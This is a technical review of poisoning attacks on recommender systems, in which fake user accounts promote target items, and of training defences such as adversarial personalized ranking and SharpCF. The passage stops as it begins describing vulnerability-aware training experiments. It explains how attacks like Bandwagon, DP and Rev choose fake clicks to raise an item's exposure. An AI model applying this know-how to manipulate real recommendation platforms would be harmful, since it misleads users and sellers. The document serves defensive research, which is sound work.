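# Adversarial training and denoising as defences of recommender systems against fake users

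## How recommenders learn from users and how fake users change them

A recommender system is software that ranks items, such as products, films or news articles, for each of its users. Most use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people. On an open website, anyone can add to that record. An attacker who registers a few hundred accounts and uses them to click on chosen items can change what the system learns, and therefore what it shows to everyone else. This is called a poisoning attack because it alters the training data. The accounts are called fake users or injected profiles, and the item the attacker wants to promote is called the target item.

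Two kinds of defence act during training. Adversarial training exposes the model to harmful changes in its internal numbers or its data so that it learns to perform well despite them. Denoising removes or down-weights interactions that probably do not reflect a real preference.

Sellers have a financial motive for such attacks. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) cites a report that each extra star in a product's rating raises the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. The paper also notes that much of the data behind recommendations is public, such as reviews on Amazon, follows on Twitter and votes on Quora, so an attacker can collect a large part of it with a crawler.

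### Learning a ranking from clicks

Most feedback in real systems is implicit, meaning that the system treats clicks, views, purchases or check-ins as signs of preference. Such data contains only positive examples. A missing purchase may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) showed why labelling every missing user-item pair as zero is risky. The system must later rank these same pairs, and a model that fitted the labels perfectly would give them all the same score.

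To score a pair at all, the model represents each user and each item by an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. Matrix factorization (MF) takes the dot product of the two vectors. If $w_u$ is the embedding of user $u$ and $h_i$ that of item $i$, the score is

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \langle w_u, h_i \rangle = \sum_f w_{uf}\, h_{if}.$$

With two numbers per vector, the model scores an item with the vector (0.9, 0.1) at 0.92 for a user with the vector (1.0, 0.2). It scores an item at (0.0, 0.5) at 0.10 for the same user, so the first item ranks higher. Real models use longer vectors, often of 64 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and nobody decides beforehand what they stand for.

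Rendle and colleagues train the embeddings on triples: a user $u$, an item $i$ that she chose and an item $j$ that she did not. The assumption is only that she prefers $i$ to $j$. Their Bayesian Personalized Ranking loss, or BPR loss, is

$$L_{\mathrm{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings and the last term keeps them from growing too large. When the chosen item scores 3 points above the other, the triple adds about 0.05 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a chosen item 3 points below adds about 3.05.

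Training draws triples at random and makes a small correction for each. Apart from the $\lambda$ term, the correction moves the chosen item's vector in the direction of the user's vector and the other item's vector in the opposite direction. It also moves the user's vector towards the chosen item's vector and away from the other item's. These moves are scaled by $1 - \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})$, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair well.

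He, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced LightGCN, which adds the graph of who interacted with what. At each layer, a user's embedding is a weighted sum of the previous layer's embeddings of the user's items, and an item's embedding is a weighted sum over its users. The weight of a link is $1/(\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|})$, where $N_u$ is the set of items that the user chose and $N_i$ is the set of users who chose the item. LightGCN then averages the layers, usually about three plus the starting one, and takes a dot product as MF does. It also trains with the BPR loss. It learns only the starting embeddings, so it has exactly as many parameters as MF.

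### How a fake user moves the target item

The attacker registers an account and clicks on the target item and some other items, known as filler items. The next time the service trains the model, it includes these clicks along with everyone else's. The BPR loss doesn't distinguish fake users from genuine ones, so training pushes the model to rank the target above other items for the fake user too.

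Rendle and colleagues do not discuss attackers, but their update rule is enough to explain the damage. The filler clicks draw the fake user's vector towards the filler items, and genuine users who chose the same items tend to have vectors in that region. Each triple with the target as the chosen item then moves the target's vector along the fake user's vector $w_v$. For a genuine user $u$, who did nothing, the score of the target $t$ changes by

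$$\Delta \hat{x}_{ut} = \alpha \left(1 - \sigma(\hat{x}_{vt} - \hat{x}_{vj})\right) \langle w_u, w_v \rangle,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gain is largest for genuine users whose vectors are long and point the same way as the fake user's, and a user whose vector points the other way sees the target fall.

The genuine user is again at (1.0, 0.2), the target item is at (0.0, 0.5), and a fake user is at (0.8, 0.4). The learning rate is 0.1, and the model currently gives the target and the unchosen item equal scores for the fake user. One training step moves the target to (0.04, 0.52), which raises the genuine user's score for it from 0.10 to 0.144. Training repeats such steps many times for every fake user.

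Genuine users' triples counteract the fake users, since the target also appears in them as the unchosen item, but this effect is weak for an obscure item. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes experiments on a version of Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at real places, with 29,858 users, 40,981 places and 1,027,370 check-ins, or about 25 check-ins per place. Tang and colleagues inject fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, which for Gowalla would be about 300. If each of them checked in at the target, an unknown place would have about twelve times the average number of check-ins. To enter a given genuine user's top 50, it would still have to outscore all but 49 of the roughly 41,000 places.

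In LightGCN a fake user has a more direct route as well, because the embedding of an item is partly a sum over its users. If hardly anyone else chose the target, fake users supply most of that sum. They also affect genuine users with whom they share items. He and colleagues derive the strength of one user's influence on another after two layers:

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}} \sum_{i \in N_u \cap N_v} \frac{1}{|N_i|}.$$

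The influence grows with the number of shared items, and it is greater when those items are unpopular and when user $v$ has few interactions.

### Four ways to choose the fake clicks

Attacks differ mainly in how they choose filler items. In the Random attack, each fake user clicks on the target and on items picked at random. It requires almost no knowledge of the system. The original version dealt with star ratings, and Tang and colleagues adapted it to clicks.

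The Bandwagon attack uses popular items as fillers, so each fake user shares items with many genuine users. In LightGCN, however, the formula above means that sharing a more popular item gives a fake user less influence over each person who chose it. An item that 1,000 people chose connects a fake user to ten times as many people as an item that 100 people chose, but with a tenth of the influence over each.

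Tang and colleagues' attack, Rev, searches for the most effective fake clicks by two-level optimisation. In the inner problem, the attacker trains a recommender, the surrogate model, on the real data plus a draft set of fake users. In the outer problem, he measures how highly the trained surrogate ranks the target for genuine users and changes the fake clicks to raise that rank. He then retrains the surrogate and repeats. Earlier attacks of this type left out of the calculation how the trained embeddings themselves depend on the fake clicks, and Tang and colleagues found that including this dependence made the attack considerably stronger. The attacker may not know the real system's design, but hopes that fake users who raise the target's rank in the surrogate will also raise it in the real system. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review of the field that lists Rev as AIA, notes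 that two-level attacks in general require substantial computation. Rev ran out of memory when Zhang and colleagues tested it on about 142,000 users sampled from MIND, a news dataset.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu et al., 2021) describes DP, an attack on recommenders that pass embeddings through a neural network instead of taking a dot product. The attack limits both the number of fake users and the number of filler items each one rates, since an account that rates thousands of items is easy to spot. The attacker trains a model to imitate the compromised recommender and uses its predictions for each fake user to help choose the fillers. On Last.fm, a music dataset, fake users amounting to 5% of the total caused unpopular target items to be recommended to about 52.6 times more genuine users. A detector based on statistical features of each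 account was good at catching fake users from older attacks but mistook roughly 30% of those from DP for genuine users.

### Measuring accuracy and exposure

To measure recommendation accuracy, researchers hide some of each user's real choices, train the recommender on the rest and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of that user's recommendation list. When one item is hidden per user, the hit ratio at $k$ (HR@k) is the share of users whose hidden item is in their top $k$. When several items are hidden per user, recall at $k$ is the average share of a user's hidden items that appear in their top $k$. Papers sometimes mix up the two names, so it is safest to compare figures only within a single paper.

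Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@k) also depends on position. A hidden item in place $p$ contributes $1/\log_2(p+1)$ to the user's total, which is divided by the highest possible total for that user. If a user's two hidden items are in places 1 and 3 of a list of 20, recall is 1 and NDCG is 0.92. If they are in places 18 and 20, recall is still 1, but NDCG falls to 0.28.

Exposure of the target requires a separate measure. The target hit ratio, T-HR@50, is the share of genuine users, among those who never chose the target item, who see it in their top 50. For a set of targets $\mathcal{T}$, Zhang and colleagues average over the items:

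$$\text{T-HR@50} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\text{users in } \mathcal{U} \setminus \mathcal{U}_t \text{ with } t \text{ in their top 50}}{|\mathcal{U} \setminus \mathcal{U}_t|},$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of genuine users and $\mathcal{U}_t$ those who had already chosen item $t$. Imagine 1,000 genuine users and two targets. Twenty users had already chosen target A, and of the other 980, 49 now see it in their top 50, which makes 5%. Nobody had chosen target B, and 10 of the 1,000 see it, or 1%. T-HR@50 is the average, 3%. The fake users' own lists do not count.

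Tang and colleagues instead use five targets and count a user as a hit if any of them appears in the user's top 50. If no user in the example saw both targets, 59 of the 1,000 users would count as hits, and the same lists would give a figure of 5.9%.

Real values are mostly far smaller. Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked with items so obscure that their T-HR@50 was zero beforehand. Against MF without any defence on Gowalla, Rev raised it to 0.246%, or about 73 users per target. The strongest attack also varied with the model. On Yelp2018, a dataset of visits to businesses, the undefended results were:

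| Attack | T-HR@50 on MF | T-HR@50 on LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.035% | 0.381% |
| Bandwagon | 0.073% | 1.286% |
| DP | 0.223% | 0.451% |
| Rev | 0.153% | 1.761% |

DP was the most effective attack on MF, although it was designed for deep models. On LightGCN, it was much less effective than the much simpler Bandwagon attack. A defence that works against one attack in this table may therefore not work against the others.

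### Three meanings of "robust"

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes filtering from robust training. Filtering finds and deletes suspicious accounts before the model learns from them. Robust training changes the learning procedure so that fake users that get through do less harm.

Researchers who call a trained model "robust" may mean any of three things. The first is that its rankings stay accurate when a tester adds a small, deliberately harmful vector to the learned embeddings. This test involves no fake users. The second is that the target item stays out of genuine users' lists after an attacker has injected profiles and the system has retrained, which is what T-HR@50 measures. The third is that the model stays accurate despite false-positive clicks, such as those made by accident or while buying a present for somebody else.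 These clicks come from genuine users, who are not working together to promote anything.

*Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), formally defines a recommender as robust if any change to the training data up to a set size alters its performance on held-out data by no more than a set tolerance. If performance means accuracy, a recommender can meet this definition even when a promotion attack succeeds. In the *Shortest Plank* experiments on Gowalla, undefended MF had an HR@20 of 11.35% on clean data, 11.31% after the Random attack and 11.24% after the Bandwagon attack. Accuracy hardly changed, yet both attacks put items into users' top 50 that had not been in any user's top 50 before.

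Low exposure also doesn't prove that a recommender is good. A system that showed everyone the same 50 bestsellers would keep out every obscure target item but serve most people badly.

A defence can therefore have one of these properties and lack the others. One reason to doubt training against shifted embeddings is that it protects the rankings implied by the training data, and once fake users are in the data, those rankings include their preference for the target. The same Gowalla experiments tested adversarial personalized ranking, a widely used form of embedding-perturbation training. Under the Random attack, it raised the HR@20 of MF from 11.3% to 12.9%, while T-HR@50 was 0.201% with the defence and 0.148% without it. The gain in accuracy was far larger than the reported variation, but the difference in exposure was within it, so the experiment gives no evidence that the defence protected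 against the Random attack on that model and dataset.

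## Experiments that perturb user and item embeddings

Adversarial personalized ranking (APR), which raised accuracy on Gowalla without measurably protecting recommendations there from the Random attack, comes from image recognition. Researchers there had found that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and that training on such altered pictures made classifiers more stable. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to recommenders. A recommender's inputs are the identities of a user and an item, and changing a user's identity gives a different person with different tastes, so He and colleagues altered the embeddings instead.

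### The objective and the training procedure

APR minimises two losses together. One is the ordinary BPR loss, and the other is the same loss after a harmful shift $\Delta$ to the embeddings:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; L_{\mathrm{BPR}}(\Theta) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta_{\mathrm{adv}}), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\mathrm{BPR}}(\hat{\Theta} + \Delta).$$

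$\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings and $\hat{\Theta}$ for their current values, which stay fixed during the search for the shift. The weight of the shifted loss is $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ that penalises long vectors in the BPR formula. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ limits the length of the shift. He et al. apply this limit to each vector separately, so every user and item vector can move by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time.

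Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, since the search for the shift maximises a loss that training then minimises. For MF the exact maximum is out of reach, so He and colleagues approximate it with a single step along the gradient $\Gamma$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \epsilon\, \frac{\Gamma}{\lVert \Gamma \rVert}.$$

For each triple, this step moves all three vectors the opposite way from the ordinary BPR correction.

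Training then runs as follows:

1. Train MF with the BPR loss alone until it has mostly converged, which took 1,000 passes through the data in the experiments.
2. Draw a batch of 512 triples and compute the harmful shift for every user and item in it.
3. Hold the shift fixed, compute the loss with and without it, and correct the embeddings to reduce the weighted sum.
4. Draw a new batch, compute a new shift from the corrected embeddings, and continue until accuracy on a separate set of hidden choices stops improving.

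He and colleagues train with BPR first because they expect the shifts to help only once the model has begun to overfit, that is, to learn chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new data. Before that point, ordinary training is enough to improve the model.

### A worked example

In a small example, a user has the embedding (1, 0), an item she chose has (0.8, 0) and another item has (0.2, 0). The chosen item leads by a margin of 0.6, which gives a BPR loss of 0.44. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the harmful step moves the user to (0.5, 0), the chosen item to (0.3, 0) and the other item to (0.7, 0). The two items now score 0.15 and 0.35, so the margin falls to −0.2, the loss rises to 0.80, and the item she did not choose ranks first.

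Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no penalty on long vectors. An ordinary BPR step moves the user to (1.021, 0) and the items to (0.835, 0) and (0.165, 0), for a margin of 0.685. An APR step moves the items further apart, to (0.863, 0) and (0.137, 0). The user stays almost in place at (0.999, 0), because the items have swapped order in the shifted version and the two losses move her vector in opposite directions. The margin after the APR step is 0.725.

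Applying the same shift again lowers the margin to −0.17 after the BPR step and to −0.14 after the APR step. The wrong item still ranks first in both cases, but the APR step reduces its lead more, and thousands of further steps can remove that lead.

### How far accuracy fell

He and colleagues used datasets of about 730,000 ratings of businesses on Yelp, 1.5 million interactions with images on Pinterest, and 1.25 million check-ins at 52,400 places on Gowalla. They hid one choice per user, trained MF with 64 numbers per vector, and ranked all the items each user had not already chosen.

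The experiments began with a model trained by BPR alone. On Gowalla, shifting the embeddings by a length of 0.4 in random directions lowered NDCG@100 by 1.6%, while adversarial shifts of the same length lowered it by 21.2%. Much of this gap arises because, in 64 dimensions, a random shift typically has only about an eighth of its length along any given direction, and it is as likely to point in a helpful direction as a harmful one.

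With $\epsilon = 1$, NDCG on Gowalla fell by 55.4%, although the share of training triples in the right order fell by only 5.1%. A triple compares a place the user chose with one random other place, and the two are usually easy to rank. To reach the top 100, a hidden choice must score higher than nearly all of the 52,400 places, including many with very similar scores. Small changes can therefore badly disrupt the top of the list while leaving most pairs in order.

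He and colleagues then applied adversarial shifts to models trained with and without APR. The percentages are the relative falls in NDCG:

| Dataset and training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, BPR | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| Yelp, APR | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest, BPR | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| Pinterest, APR | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla, BPR | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
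| Gowalla, APR | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |

APR used $\epsilon = 0.5$ during training, so the larger values test it on stronger perturbations than it was trained on. It still at least halved the damage. Random shifts were tested only on the model trained by BPR, so it's unknown how much APR changes their effect.

This table is hard to interpret because the two models' vectors differ in length. He and colleagues found that APR makes embeddings longer, which reduces the relative size of a fixed shift. Doubling every vector in the worked example puts the user at (2, 0) and the items at (1.6, 0) and (0.4, 0). Every score is then four times as large, so no ranking changes. But a shift of 0.5 per vector now leaves a margin of 0.3, and the chosen item stays first. By this test the doubled model is more robust, although it gives the same recommendations.

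He and colleagues recognise that such scaling is a trivial solution, and point out that it could not improve accuracy on hidden choices, which APR did. This is good evidence that APR does more than lengthen the vectors, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in the table comes from length. A test that set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of each vector's length would have separated the effect of length from APR's other effects.

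### Shifts built up in several steps

The tests also attacked the model with the same one-step method used to train it, and a single step doesn't always find the worst shift within the limit. In the worked example, the step shortened the user's vector to (0.5, 0), which increases the error as long as the chosen item is ahead. Once the items have swapped places, a longer user vector increases the error. With the user at (1.5, 0) and the items still at (0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0), the margin is −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. No vector has moved by more than 0.5, yet the margin is three times as far below zero as the −0.2 that the single step produced.

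Several small steps can find this shift. With steps of 0.125, the first three bring the user to (0.625, 0) and the items to (0.425, 0) and (0.575, 0), which already reverses the order of the items. From the fourth step on, the gradient for the user points the other way, so her vector grows again while the items move to their limits. After ten steps, her vector is (1.5, 0).

In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) tested two multi-step methods from image recognition. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the learned embeddings, takes a small step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats, trimming any change that exceeds a set limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same but first shifts the embeddings at random. They used 935,875 listening records from Last.fm, covering 2,847 users and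 33,164 items, and MovieLens 1M, which has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. They treated every rating, high or low, as a sign of interest.

They trained one MF model with BPR for 2,000 passes. For the other they took the same model after 1,000 passes and trained it for 1,000 more with APR. The table gives NDCG@10 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, with the BIM and PGD figures averaged over different numbers of steps:

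| Dataset and training | No shift | One step | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, BPR | 0.2033 | 0.1216 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| Last.fm, APR | 0.2421 | 0.2147 | 0.1010 | 0.1030 |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.0447 | 0.0368 | 0.0174 | 0.0172 |
| MovieLens, APR | 0.0462 | 0.0419 | 0.0228 | 0.0231 |

On Last.fm, the one-step shift reduced the APR-trained model's NDCG by about 11%, and the multi-step shifts reduced it by about 58%. Under PGD, its NDCG fell from 0.1448 after 20 steps to 0.1154 after 30 and 0.1106 after 50. The BPR-trained model did far worse, with an NDCG of 0.0080 after 25 steps of PGD, close to that of a recommender that picks items at random. On MovieLens, the advantage of APR was much smaller, and both models lost at least half their NDCG.

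BIM and PGD did about equally well, unlike in image recognition, where the random start tends to make PGD stronger. Anelli and colleagues suggest that BPR is less sensitive to the starting point because its gradients depend on differences between pairs of items.

They describe these comparisons as having a fixed perturbation budget, but their formulas limit the two kinds of shift differently. The one-step shift has a total length of $\epsilon$. For BIM and PGD, the limit applies separately to each of the 64 numbers in a vector. Each step has length $\epsilon/4$, so 25 steps in similar directions can add up to 6.25 times $\epsilon$ before any number reaches its limit. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the multi-step shift can be more than 3 units long, while the one-step shift is 0.5 units long.

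The same problem affects another of their results. They found that 25 steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$ did about as much damage as one step with $\epsilon = 0.5$. They conclude that iterative methods need only a fifth of the budget, but 25 steps of 0.025 can cover a distance of 0.625, more than the single step's 0.5. The worked example shows that several steps can do more harm than one under the same limit, so the advantage of BIM and PGD is probably real, though its size in these experiments is uncertain.

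PGD did more damage to the BPR-trained model when the data were sparser. Anelli and colleagues made ten smaller versions of each dataset by removing users and items with few interactions. PGD cut the model's accuracy by 43.8% in a version of MovieLens that contained about 5% of all possible user-item pairs, and by 28.9% in a version with about 14%. Density made much less difference to the model trained with APR. Earlier work had found that injected profiles also do less damage in denser data. This similarity suggests that the two kinds of attack may be related, but both effects could simply result from having more evidence about each item, and a defence against one attack need not work against the other.

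### Why accuracy rose without an attack

The most widely quoted result for APR comes from unperturbed data. He and colleagues measured an average gain of 11.2% over BPR across three datasets, two metrics (hit ratio and NDCG) and two list lengths (50 and 100 items). The average gain was about 6% on Pinterest, 11% on Yelp and 16% on Gowalla. MF with APR also beat NeuMF, a larger model that uses a neural network, by 2.9% on average.

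Extra training time doesn't explain the gain. After the first 1,000 passes, He and colleagues continued to train one copy of the model with BPR and switched another to APR. The BPR copy improved little in the second thousand passes, while the APR copy improved markedly soon after the switch. On Yelp, the best HR@100 was 0.1721 with BPR and 0.1881 with APR.

A better explanation is regularisation, any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. MF has 64 adjustable numbers for each user, and many users have at most a few dozen recorded choices. The model can therefore reproduce those choices almost perfectly with numbers that depend on narrow margins. APR penalises narrow margins because a small shift in the numbers reverses them. The patterns that remain tend to be broader ones that many users share, which are more likely to predict a hidden choice.

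The results for different vector lengths support this reading. APR helped least in models with few numbers per vector, which have little capacity to overfit, and an APR-trained model with 32 numbers per vector beat a BPR-trained model with 64 on all three datasets. The perturbation size also behaved like a regularisation setting. Perturbations below about 0.1 made little difference, those around 0.5 worked best, and those above 1 sharply reduced accuracy because they obscured the patterns in the data.

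Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, put the explanation into mathematical form. They first varied the weight $\lambda$ on four datasets and found that, once it was large, they could drop the ordinary BPR loss altogether without a significant change in accuracy. That leaves only the loss after the worst shift, which they split into two parts:

$$\max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta) = L(\Theta) + R(\Theta), \qquad R(\Theta) = \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta) - L(\Theta).$$

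The term $R(\Theta)$ is the sharpness of the loss, which is how much the loss can rise when the embeddings move a short distance. In the worked example, the one-step shift raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.80, which gives a sharpness of 0.36.

Ordinary training looks for embeddings with a low loss. APR looks for embeddings whose loss is low and stays low when they are changed slightly. New data changes the loss function slightly and moves its minima a little. If the loss was low all around the trained embeddings, it will still be fairly low after this shift, but if it rose steeply around them, it may now be much higher.

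Chen and colleagues also state a bound that links flatness to error on new data. The bound assumes that the training data and the new data come from the same source. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for the held-out choices in an accuracy test, but it fails when an attacker writes part of the training data, because genuine users' future choices do not follow the fake users' pattern.

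Their experiments repeat the comparison of APR with BPR on different data splits and with 128 numbers per vector. APR is about 10.5% more accurate than BPR on average across all their datasets and accuracy measures, which is close to the original figure. APR's accuracy gain is thus better established than its resistance to shifted embeddings, and the gain can occur without any security benefit.

### SharpCF

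The shift roughly doubles APR's training time, because each batch needs one calculation to find the shift and another to correct the embeddings. Chen and colleagues designed SharpCF to reach the same flat minima of the loss without computing any shift.

It relies on two approximations. The first is that for a short shift, sharpness is roughly $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes. Penalising that length directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, but the length also determines how fast ordinary training lowers the loss. The second approximation is that a training step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$. Over many steps, these falls add up to the difference between the loss at the start and the loss at the end, so a large difference means that the gradients along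 the way have been large.

Comparing losses from different times has a practical drawback. Each pass through the data draws new unchosen items at random, so the two losses would cover different triples. Chen and colleagues instead compare the scores of the chosen items, which stay the same from pass to pass. For a batch $B$ of user-item pairs in pass $e$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SharpCF}} = L_{\mathrm{BPR}}(\Theta_e) + \frac{\lambda}{|B|} \sum_{(u,i) \in B} \left(\hat{x}_{ui}(\Theta_e) - \hat{x}_{ui}(\Theta_{e-3})\right)^2.$$

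If a pair's score was 2.0 three passes ago and is 2.3 now, the pair adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the sum. The penalty slows the growth of scores that are still changing quickly. As with APR, training starts with BPR alone, here for 200 passes.

The link between this penalty and sharpness is loose. At the exact bottom of a valley the overall gradient is zero, whether the sides are steep or gentle, so a small recent change in scores doesn't prove that the valley is broad. The penalty can only influence the route by which the model gets there and how it responds to differences between batches. Its practical results were nonetheless good:

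| Dataset | Recall@20, BPR | Recall@20, APR | Recall@20, SharpCF | Seconds per pass, BPR / APR / SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.3025 | 0.3126 | 0.3179 | 16.5 / 30.5 / 17.1 |
| Gowalla | 0.1674 | 0.1784 | 0.1838 | 28.3 / 50.1 / 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0591 | 0.0673 | 0.0686 | 45.8 / 88.6 / 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0366 | 0.0421 | 0.0451 | 127.8 / 230.1 / 128.9 |

SharpCF beat BPR by 18.1% and APR by 6.8% on average across all measures. It took about as long as BPR but needed some extra memory to store old scores.

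To check for flatness, Chen and colleagues moved the trained embeddings along a random direction and plotted the loss. The curves for APR and SharpCF were flatter than the curve for BPR on all four datasets. However, a random direction is a mild test. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that random shifts hardly hurt a BPR-trained model, but adversarial shifts, which are chosen to do harm, damaged it. Chen and colleagues did not measure SharpCF's accuracy under one-step or multi-step adversarial shifts. Their results support SharpCF as a regulariser that needs little computation, but do not show whether it can replace APR as a defence.

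### Effects on coverage, novelty and popularity bias

Higher accuracy can come with a narrower choice of items. Anelli and colleagues measured this on the unperturbed models as well. Coverage is the number of different items that appear in at least one user's top 10:

| Measure | Last.fm, BPR | Last.fm, APR | MovieLens, BPR | MovieLens, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | 6,220 | 3,847 | 2,247 | 1,486 |
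| Shannon entropy | 11.35 | 9.98 | 9.63 | 8.30 |
| Expected free discovery | 0.514 | 0.599 | 0.098 | 0.097 |

APR reduced coverage by 38% on Last.fm and by 34% on MovieLens. It also reduced Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the recommendations are spread over items. On Last.fm, entropy fell from 11.35 to 9.98. With logarithms to base 2, these values correspond to even spreads over about 2,600 and 1,000 items. On MovieLens, the equivalent number fell from about 790 to about 320. So even among the items that APR still recommended, a smaller group took up more of the lists.

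Expected free discovery measures novelty by giving more weight to correct recommendations of less popular items. It rose by 16% on Last.fm and barely changed on MovieLens. Because it counts only correct recommendations, it tends to rise with accuracy. Accuracy, measured by NDCG, rose by 19% on Last.fm and 3% on MovieLens. Novelty therefore rose less than accuracy on both datasets, which suggests that the additional correct recommendations were skewed slightly towards popular items.

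These figures come from a BPR model with no penalty on long vectors, so a better-tuned baseline might have given a smaller difference. They also come from only one pair of trained models per dataset. Still, the fall in coverage is large and appears in two very different datasets.

The update rule may explain this. For example, with a user at (2, 0), a chosen item at (1.6, 0) and another item at (0.1, 0), the margin is 3. The model already ranks the pair well, so the ordinary loss moves the chosen item by only 0.09 times the learning rate. After a harmful shift of 0.5 per vector, the margin is 0.75, and the shifted loss moves the chosen item a further 0.48 times the learning rate in the same direction. APR therefore keeps raising the scores of chosen items long after BPR would have nearly stopped. Popular items are the chosen item in many triples, but the unchosen item is drawn at random,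 so all items are about equally likely to fill that role. The extra updates therefore favour items that are already popular.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Merra (2021), formally analyses how adversarial training reduces recommendation quality. It examines how this training amplifies popularity bias, an excessive tendency to recommend popular items, and compares the updates that popular and less popular items receive before and after APR begins.

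Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions, because a model may recommend fewer of the less popular items but recommend those to the right users. This could explain why Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict the loss of coverage. They grouped the items in Gowalla and Amazon-Book by number of interactions and found that APR and SharpCF were more accurate than BPR for items with few. The grouping was also coarse. The lowest group contained all items with fewer than 100 interactions, and since the average place in Gowalla has about 25, at least three quarters of all places must belong to it. An improvement across that group is weak evidence of an improvement for the items with ten or so interactions that an attacker would be likely to promote.

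### Shifted embeddings and fake users

None of these experiments adds fake users to the data or measures how many people see a target item. He and colleagues note that "robustness" in recommender research usually means resistance to injected profiles, and they call that work "orthogonal" to their own. Anelli and colleagues write that they use their shifts to look for weaknesses in what the model has learned, not to represent an intruder who edits its parameters. They suggest that a comparable change might occur when the system updates its embeddings after new users or products arrive. Because fake users are new users, this suggestion is the closest any of these studies comes to a link with poisoning, but Anelli and colleagues did not test it.

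Chen and colleagues cite false-positive clicks in real data as a reason for adversarial training, but add no such clicks in their experiments. They note that noisy data differs in nature from a carefully constructed perturbation. Merra's thesis also separates injected profiles from perturbations of the parameters. It treats the profiles as attacks on integrity, which change what the system recommends, and the perturbations as attacks on availability, which make the recommendations useless in general.

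The shift in APR lowers the ranking of chosen items for all users in a batch, whereas a promotion attack raises one item and leaves most rankings alone. A model can therefore learn to withstand widespread small disturbances without becoming any harder to move in one particular direction. The limit $\epsilon$ doesn't constrain the attacker either, because the system retrains on his data, which can move the target's vector any distance from where it would otherwise have been.

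APR can strengthen a fake user's effect. Suppose that the user at (1, 0) in the worked example is fake and that the item she chose, at (0.8, 0), is the target. The ordinary BPR step raises the target's score for a genuine user at (1.0, 0.2) by 0.035, and the APR step raises it by 0.063. The initial BPR stage does not help, because the model learns from the fake clicks for 1,000 passes before APR begins.

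APR also strengthens the corrections from genuine users that push the target down, but these are few. If training draws one unchosen place at random for each check-in, each place in the version of Gowalla with about 25 check-ins per place is drawn about 25 times per pass. In the same pass, 300 fake users make the target the chosen item 300 times.

Regularisation could still weaken an attack that works only through narrow margins, by fitting each fake user's vector to an unusual combination of items, because APR removes those margins. But when hundreds of accounts choose the same target, they produce a broad and consistent pattern, which APR tends to preserve. The balance between these effects probably depends on the attack and the model. Embedding-perturbation tests cannot measure it because their training data contains no attack.

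## Embedding-perturbation training tested against injected fake users

Zhang and colleagues tested vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) by adding fake users to the training data. VAT is a variant of adversarial personalized ranking (APR) in which the perturbation size differs from user to user. They ran the same attacks on undefended models and on models trained with plain APR or SharpCF for comparison.

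### Datasets, models and attacks

The experiments used the datasets Gowalla, Yelp2018 (31,668 users and 38,048 businesses) and MIND (141,920 users and 36,214 news articles). Zhang et al. removed users and items with fewer than ten interactions. They trained MF and LightGCN on 80% of each user's history, holding out a tenth of that to choose settings, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. They chose the perturbation size for APR from ten values between 0.1 and 1.0.

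Each attack added fake users equal to 1% of the number of genuine users, or about 300 accounts on Gowalla, 320 on Yelp2018 and 1,400 on MIND. The attacker did not know the model's internal design. The fake users promoted five obscure items, for which T-HR@50 started at zero. The four attacks were Random, Bandwagon, DP and Rev. There are no results for Rev on MIND, which leaves 22 combinations of dataset, model and attack.

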